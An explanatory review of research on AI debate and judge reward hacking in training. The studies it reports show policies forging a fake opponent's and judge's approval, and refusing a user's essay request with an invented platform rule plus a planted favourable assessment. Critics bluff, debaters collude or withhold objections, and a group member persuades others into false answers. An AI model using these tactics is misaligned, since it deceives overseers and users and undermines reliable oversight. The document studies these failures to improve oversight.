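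Assigning debaters to lie is still useful for finding a judge's weaknesses. If a judge is fooled by a reluctant liar with a fixed position and no practice, we shouldn't expect it to resist a skilled one. But beating the reluctant liar is a much weaker test than beating a model in training, which can learn which arguments that judge falls for.

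## Training a model against an AI judge, with and without an opponent

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate can stop a model from hacking its judge during training. They trained the same model against the same judge with and without an opponent.

### A weaker judge and a stronger solver

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and the researchers held back half of them to measure progress. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-back problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training it was better at the problems than its judge.

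In the version without an opponent, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic, which replied to the solution before the judge voted. The solver's reward was r, its share of the votes, and the critic's was 1 − r. A third version used no judge and rewarded the policy whenever its answer matched the known one. In the first two versions, the known answers were used only for measurement.

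To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 6 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.69. If the policy then learns to make its answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 69 right ones and 27 wrong ones, the reward rises from 69% to 96% while the coefficient falls to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues count such a fall during training as reward hacking.

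### What the policy learned without an opponent

With training against the judge alone, accuracy on the held-back problems rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising.

One problem shows what the policy was doing by then. During the day, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, in order, and the secretary always types the top letter. Given only that letter 8 was typed before lunch, the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The policy's solution was 2⁷, or 128, because any of letters 1 to 7 might be left, but this took for granted that letter 9 always comes next. The correct count is 704, which includes the cases where letter 9 has already been typed or arrives later in the afternoon.

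The policy then added a review of its own work to the part of the answer that the judge could read. In this review, an opponent named Bob checked each step and found no flaws, and a judge found the logic sound. No such opponent took part in this version of the training. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer.

This impersonation appeared in about 90% of the policy's solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge had instructions from the start to ignore persuasive language.

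This resembles prompt injection because the solution contains passages that sound as if someone else wrote them. If models identify a speaker largely by style, as Ye and colleagues found, a forged verdict may have some of the influence of a real one. But no attacker wrote these passages. Presumably the policy produced a few such remarks by chance, the judge accepted those solutions more often, and training made the remarks more common. The solver's prompt mentioned both a judge and an opponent called Bob, which gave the policy roles to imitate from the beginning, so a different prompt might have led to a different trick.

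Researchers at Meta and Yale observed something even closer to prompt injection, on everyday requests instead of mathematics. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they used one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained small judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies against the small judges. After about 1,000 steps, a policy built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had learned a reply that it could use for almost any request. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits, it wrote a refusal stating that platform rules forbade essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, followed by a favourable assessment of the refusal and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for.

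The large model gave these refusals high scores, although OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by their source. Describing the trick in its prompt didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark with different requests and a different scoring method. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the small model above Gemini 2.5. Policies built on two other models did less well on this benchmark, so the training method doesn't guarantee this success.

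The policy learned this strategy when it was trained against the better small judges, which reasoned before giving a score. When a judge scored without reasoning, the policy fooled that judge but not the large model. Larger non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the hacking.

### Adding a critic

With a critic, the judge's reliability held up for much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The table shows the highest accuracy that Kenton and colleagues measured on the held-back problems:

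| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.30% |

The paper's headline figure treats the known-answer result as a ceiling and asks how much of the distance to it the critic recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

So the 45% corresponds to about two percentage points of accuracy. It is also sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. The figure would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

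What happened after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who has no known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment. If accuracy stays near its peak, the developer doesn't have to guess when to stop. However, the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that learns more slowly should also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so the critic may not account for all of the stability. Slower learning doesn't explain the higher peak.

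The transcripts suggest that a critic can help in the way debate's inventors hoped. In one, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression, and it used a boundary value that no positive numbers could reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the solution. In another, the solver was right, but the critic invented a problem with a special case. The judge checked the objection and dismissed it.

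Several simpler remedies did worse than no remedy. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking, since the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. The AI-feedback stage of constitutional AI also compares two answers, though the experiment here was preliminary and on mathematics. Making the solver write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, led to a lower peak and a steeper decline.

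### The critic hacks the judge too

The critic's first prompt described it as an honest broker whose main duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but the reward later overrode this instruction. The critic's reward was 1 − r, so conceding lost it votes, and late in training it rarely conceded anything. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest case against the solver, led to the same behaviour.

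That could also work in the developers' favour. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, though it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since prompted behaviour is easier to unlearn than behaviour acquired in training.

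Their results also depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, long critiques won on nearly every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a 150-word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real errors.

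In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle, because developers keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic can therefore argue its case whatever the facts, like a defence lawyer. Kenton and colleagues admit that the critic did not meet even this standard, since much of what it wrote was capital letters and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The critic also has a built-in advantage, because it can adapt its attack to a solution the solver has already committed to.

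A further experiment shows that the results depend heavily on the judge's own ability. The researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Adding a round of rebuttal by the solver raised accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge achieved with a critic alone. The judge also focused on the mathematics again, although the solver's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations too. Rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge.

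Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic on solutions from a fixed solver, with rewards based on known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. A critic that can identify the right verdict may still fail to persuade the judge, which limits what even an honest opponent can contribute.

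### When accuracy and judge hacking rise together

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with open models earlier in 2026, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both solver and critic on school competition problems. Its accuracy rose during training, but so did judge hacking. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

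Accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because reinforcement learning mostly compares answers to the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 5%. The judge now makes far more mistakes, but it still rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, so the solver still has a reason to be right. A solver that impersonates the judge does more damage, because it raises the acceptance of wrong answers until they are rewarded almost as often as right ones. A critic that makes the judge too strict is therefore less harmful than a solver that makes it too lenient, provided that the judge doesn't reject everything. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits, the judge nearly did reject everything.

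Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome partly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini policy still had much to learn about solving and criticising. The two experiments also differ in their models, judges and game rules, so this explanation remains a guess.

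Training runs are expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, used selection as a stand-in. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open model then judged them, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side submitted the best of several attempts. If the judge's scores rank N answers from 1 (worst) to N (best), the best of n random draws is the answer with rank k with probability

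(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and ten draws, the answer the judge rates highest has an 18% chance of being selected, up from 2% with a single draw. More draws select more strongly for answers the judge rates highly, without changing any model's weights.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. With a critic, selection raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, selection helped even without a critic, and the extra rounds helped more. On proofs written in Lean, a language that a computer can check, a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and giving the solver more room to think helped more than a debate. Longer debates resisted judge hacking in two of the three areas, on a total of 28 problems.

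Selecting the best critiques made no significant difference. Most of the benefit came from having a critic at all, which seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that the critic must learn alongside the solver. In their preliminary runs, fixed critics were no better than the judge alone. Both findings could be right, because choosing among 50 solutions applies far less pressure than a full training run, in which a solver has time to learn what a fixed critic always misses. Gould and colleagues also note that their method can't detect a trick that works across many problems, since it treats each problem separately.

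### How far a judge can be fooled

Other work from 2026 examines how bad the hacking can get without an opponent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and train on its verdicts. The share of answers that passed its judging rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

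The difference between the two shares depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · m

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy. Accuracy was 0.21 before training, so the limit was 0.79, and the measured gap reached 0.74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When it could reason, accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. The 0.74 gap therefore describes a model working near the limit of its ability, and we shouldn't expect the same gap from one that usually answers correctly. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, hacking appeared in only three of five runs.

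The wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in training. One test used a panel of three models from different companies and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. Training against the whole panel made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges.

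Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison nearly eliminated the problem. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. A judge that answers first can accept a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. However, this method requires a problem that the judge can solve and that has a definite answer. On programming tasks, the smallest judge did worse when it answered first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method is therefore least useful for the questions debate is meant for, which the judge can't solve itself.

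#### Judge strength or the gap to the policy

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their test reduced the judge's ability and widened its distance from the policy at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two effects by training two small Qwen models against a range of judges, in 12 combinations.

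Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. With p for the policy's accuracy at the start, the gap is

log[AUC / (1 − AUC)] − log[p / (1 − p)]

A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the policy. In a comparison that Wang had specified in advance, the policy fooled the judge with the larger gap 3.5 times sooner. That judge had an AUC of 0.844 and supervised a policy that was right 33% of the time, a gap of 2.40. The other judge was better, with an AUC of 0.873, but it supervised a policy that was right 61% of the time, a gap of only 1.49. If the gap determined how quickly policies fool judges, the first judge should have taken longer to fool.

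Better judges also ended up accepting fewer of the wrong answers. The correlation between a judge's quality and how deeply the policy eventually fooled it was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The 12 combinations were too few to statistically separate the two explanations for the speed of hacking. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy, and the one smaller judge solved almost as many problems as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about a judge that is clearly outmatched, the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind.

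#### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that the first to be exploited is the one that earns the most undeserved rewards at the start:

exposure = answers per training step · share showing the pattern · share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts it less reliably. The researchers tested this with empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", which some judges accept as correct solutions. The policy learned to exploit such a pattern in 12 of their 36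 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

A developer could use this to find the most likely trick before training begins, but researchers have tried the method only under artificial conditions. They had to plant the patterns in the policy beforehand because it almost never produced them naturally. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward. Exposure at the start also predicts only the first trick. In several runs, a different pattern with a higher acceptance rate later became dominant.

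A policy that has found a trick for convincing the judge can use it on every problem. Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on a fifth of their data. The ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's errors are much the same from one problem to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

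Like an opponent, a penalty during training can slow judge hacking. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained without the KL penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy with no such restraint soon fooled a small judge with stray brackets and web-page tags. Either a KL penalty or a penalty on steep gradients prevented the worst of this hacking. But the Meta and Yale researchers found that a KL penalty didn't stop their policies from hacking judges that scored without reasoning, so whether it helps seems to depend on the task and the judge.

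### From mathematics to written principles

All of these debate experiments used mathematics, code or puzzles, where a program can check the result. None trained a model on a constitution's principles. A judge applying such principles has to decide which of two answers is more honest or less harmful. There is no answer key to show when the judge starts making mistakes, so nobody could calculate a figure like the 45% for that kind of training. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on subjective questions.

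The Meta and Yale experiment comes closest, because its judges scored everyday answers by written rules about helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. It shows that a policy can hack such a judge, but it had no critic. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains models with a judge that applies a constitution, and mixes this training with coding tasks that reward cheating to see what the constitution adds. It doesn't test whether an opponent keeps the judge reliable.

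Kenton and colleagues propose studying debate on subjective tasks by using a stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of known answers. That would be a reasonable first step, but a model trained against a much smaller judge produced the invented policies that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. People would need to check a stronger judge's approval before anyone could take it as evidence that debate had worked.

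## Collusion and bad-faith participants

Debaters collude when they jointly steer the judge to a wrong verdict. Bob might notice a flaw in Alice's argument and say nothing, which is the opposite of the failure in the training experiments, where critics objected too much. The rules also allow both debaters to give the same answer, so both might give the same false one.

Debaters with a shared blind spot can produce the same transcript as colluding debaters without intending to mislead anyone. If both learned the same mistake in training, Bob accepts Alice's false claim because he believes it. A larger reward for finding errors wouldn't help, since he has no objection to make. It might persuade a colluding Bob to raise the objection he is withholding.

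### Why opposed rewards discourage collusion

Alice's reward and Bob's always add up to 1, so no agreement can make both debaters better off. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for honesty, but saw that this would invite collusion. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could tell lies that fit together and both collect the reward. Kovařík and Carey (2019) also warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that debaters gain a reason to collaborate once their rewards are no longer opposed.

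Suppose Alice and Bob are equally able, so each wins half of their debates when both argue honestly. Over 100 debates, each can expect 50 points. If they agree to take turns winning with false answers, each still gets 50 points. Neither debater loses expected points by keeping to the agreement, but the rewards give each a reason to break it.

Bob can break the agreement in the first debate he is supposed to lose. If he exposes Alice's lie and the judge believes him 90% of the time, he gets 0.9 points on average instead of none. Alice can retaliate by ending the agreement, but Bob can still average half a point in each of the remaining 99 debates by playing well. His expected total is 0.9 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.4 points. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that remembering past debates shouldn't change the best way to play.

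A gain of 0.4 points in 100 debates is a weak incentive for a debater that plans over the whole series. The incentive is much stronger if training rewards each debate separately, because the debater then chooses between 0.9 and 0. But training can reinforce an objection only if Bob sometimes makes it.

### Copies of one model

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters, so that neither is strong enough to make false claims the other can't refute. However, copies of one model may be able to predict each other well enough to coordinate without exchanging messages. A model whose goal was a high total reward for its copies would also have no reason to compete, because the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1.

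Training can still set the copies against each other by crediting each side's statements with that side's own reward. Kenton and colleagues did this, and their critic came to concede almost nothing. This is only weak evidence against collusion, since nothing suggests that the model had the goal of making the judge decide wrongly.

### Goals outside the game

The argument that opposed rewards prevent collusion covers only the rewards that the judge gives. If both debaters also want the judge to be wrong, a false verdict can benefit both.

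Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses a game in which several AI agents know which of two answers is right and a person doesn't. The agents answer in turn and then present evidence. Those whose answer the person chooses share one point, and every agent slightly prefers the person to be wrong. The true answer is slightly easier to support, so it wins if equal numbers of agents defend each answer.

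With two agents, both tell the truth. If the first lied, the second could tell the truth, win the tie and take the whole point. With three agents, all of them lie:

1. If the first two disagree, the third will get half a point whichever side it joins, so it picks the false answer.
2. The second agent can foresee this. If the first has told the truth, the second gets half a point by lying and only a third by agreeing.
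3. The first agent expects the others to outvote it if it tells the truth, so it lies too.

Sornwanee proves that any even number of agents will tell the truth under these conditions and any odd number will lie. The agents never make a deal, because each chooses its best option given what the others will do. Even two agents that slightly prefer the person to be right will both lie if the true answer is slightly harder to support.

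The reassuring result for two agents depends on them only weakly preferring a wrong verdict. Exposing a lie earns the second agent an extra half point, so it would repeat the lie if it valued a wrong verdict at more than half a point. Sornwanee's theorem excludes preferences this strong. It also assumes that the agents reason perfectly and that the person ignores how the agents selected their evidence, so the odd-even pattern is unlikely to describe real models closely.

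A debater may also pursue an outside goal without causing a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. In the paper's mathematical model, the debater shifts each of its probability estimates by a small amount Δ, too little for the opponent to prove an error. Over T rounds, the information this reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit. The opponent can catch smaller shifts by checking the average error over many rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can detect shifts about a tenth as large as checking a single round can, but it requires more work from the judge.

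### When the judge joins in

A debater has no reason to expose a lie if the judge is on the liar's side. Kovařík and Carey consider debaters who bribe or threaten the judge, and point out that this can work even if the debaters couldn't follow through, as long as the judge believes they would. Irving and colleagues raise a more extreme possibility, in which a debater tampers with the software so that both sides always win. They hope the other debater would report the attempt to win the debate, but that debater would have to prefer winning one debate to winning all of them.

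Because human time is expensive, developers would probably train a model to imitate human judges and use it for most debates. That model could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

### The reply in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy because training would reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people.

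One proposed answer to collusion is an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't passing up substantial rewards. A debater who ignores a flaw passes up the reward for pointing it out, so this evidence could let developers rule out this kind of collusion without knowing the debater's motives. For example, suppose exposing a flaw is worth 0.9 points. If developers could show that no other strategy would earn a debater more than 0.01 extra points per debate on average, the debater could be deliberately ignoring a flaw in at most about 1.1% of debates.

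Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain such a guarantee. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls. If it does, the earlier training had left some of her weaknesses unexploited. But Bob could also hold back during the extra training, so a stable reward wouldn't prove much unless he was trustworthy. They call the missing guarantee a major gap and conclude that the safety case as a whole is not strong with current techniques. They also warn that copies of the system might coordinate across runs that developers had tried to keep separate.

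The paper suggests testing whether the judge model is capable of deception, but leaves open whether this would work for very capable judges. In an online discussion, Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, acknowledged that the paper says little about collusion with the judge. Buhl suggested that the judge could be much less capable than the debaters, which might leave it unable to hold back strategically. But weaker judges are easier to fool, as Kenton and colleagues found when they switched off their judge's reasoning. Buhl was also unsure whether debaters would learn honesty or subtle manipulation.

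Nobody appears to have observed debaters colluding against a judge during training. The concern comes from game theory and from speculation about the goals more capable models might have. Current experiments can't show whether the concern is justified, because they mostly use models with no known reason to collude. Successful collusion would also be hard to recognise, since the transcript could look like honest agreement or a shared mistake.

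### One bad participant in a group discussion

Researchers know much more about what happens when one model in a group acts in bad faith. In experiments on this, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often before a majority vote. Many papers also call this debate, but the models are supposed to share a goal, and none gets a reward for exposing an error.

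Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, gave one of three models a wrong answer and told it to convince the others. The group's accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40%, and adding members or rounds did little to help. Some of this loss would occur without any persuasion. If three models each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 78% of the time. If one always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when the other two are both right, which happens 49% of the time.

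The bad member voted wrongly from the start, so changes in accuracy during the discussion are better evidence of persuasion. Between the first and last rounds, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points in groups of GPT-3.5 models. GPT-4o groups were the most resistant, with changes from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.

Companies have since replaced those models, but a trained persuader can still greatly reduce a group's accuracy. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained a model to mislead three honest Qwen3.5-9B models. The honest models' accuracy on difficult questions fell from 69% to 25%. The researchers counted only the honest models' votes, so the whole fall came from persuasion. A monitoring model flagged 13% of these discussions, compared with 59% for the strongest earlier attack.

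Ju and colleagues then trained the honest models to stick to the answers they had given when no attacker was present, which largely removed the effect. This defence might teach models to ignore good objections, so it also needs testing on honest disagreements.

Even an unsophisticated attacker can succeed by repeating itself. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in discussions where ten participants debated a factual question for 16 rounds. Each honest participant gave its private answer after every round. Without an attacker, 0.6% of honest participants ended with the false answer chosen for the attack. That rose to 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three.

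The presence of other honest models gave little protection. When Huang and colleagues paired one attacker with a single honest model, 45.6% of the honest models ended with the false answer, compared with 39.3% in groups of ten on the same questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Models that still had the right answer openly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. In groups with three attackers, honest participants privately gave the false answer after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%, so someone reading the discussion would underestimate how often they had been misled. The participants had not been warned about attackers or told to check claims, which probably made them easier to mislead than a debate opponent would be.

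A bad-faith participant can also distort the information a group retains. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 models each had part of the evidence from a news article. After three rounds, an honest group retained 46.5% of the critical facts, while a group with one malicious member retained 19.3%. GPT-4.1 could identify all the false information when it had the full article, so the failure came from how the group shared its evidence. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) finds that discussion amplifies whichever direction the evidence first points, and that one deceiver raised the share of discussions ending without a consensus by about 20 percentage points.

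Longer arguments help attackers here, as they helped the critics that hacked their judges. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), expanding one adversary's argument from a sentence to three paragraphs made the deciding model less accurate on most tasks.

### Replacing the contest with cooperation

Some researchers think competition is a problem because it rewards persuasion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two models work together to find the source of their disagreement. They take up to five turns. In each turn, a model identifies the disputed point, reconsiders its answer, and either keeps it or adopts the other model's. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and decides.

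They tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two models had disagreed and one of them was right. The table shows average accuracy across two pairs of models and two weak judges:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both models advise separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better model's original answer | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the two models at random. Cooperation did better, but not as well as always trusting the stronger model, which was the same one on all three sets of questions. Cooperation's advantage over debate ranged from 4.3 points for one pair to 21.3 for the other. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

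The judge provided hardly any independent check on the models' answers. The two models reached a consensus in at least 96% of cases, and as judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 consensus answers it reviewed. Most errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both models settle on the wrong answer. The method mainly measures how well two models can correct each other.

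Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would leave debate and cooperation "similarly vulnerable". They didn't test this, and the group discussions give reason to doubt it. In the cooperative version, a dishonest model only has to convince its partner, whose instructions encourage it to consider changing its mind. Once the partner is convinced, the judge will almost certainly agree. In a debate, the other model has a reason to keep objecting.

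The difference would matter more in training, which Jiang and colleagues left for future work. If a developer gave both models one point whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they would score the same for a false consensus as for a true one, and neither could gain by exposing the other. Jiang and colleagues recognise the danger of agreement traps and call for safeguards against collusive errors.
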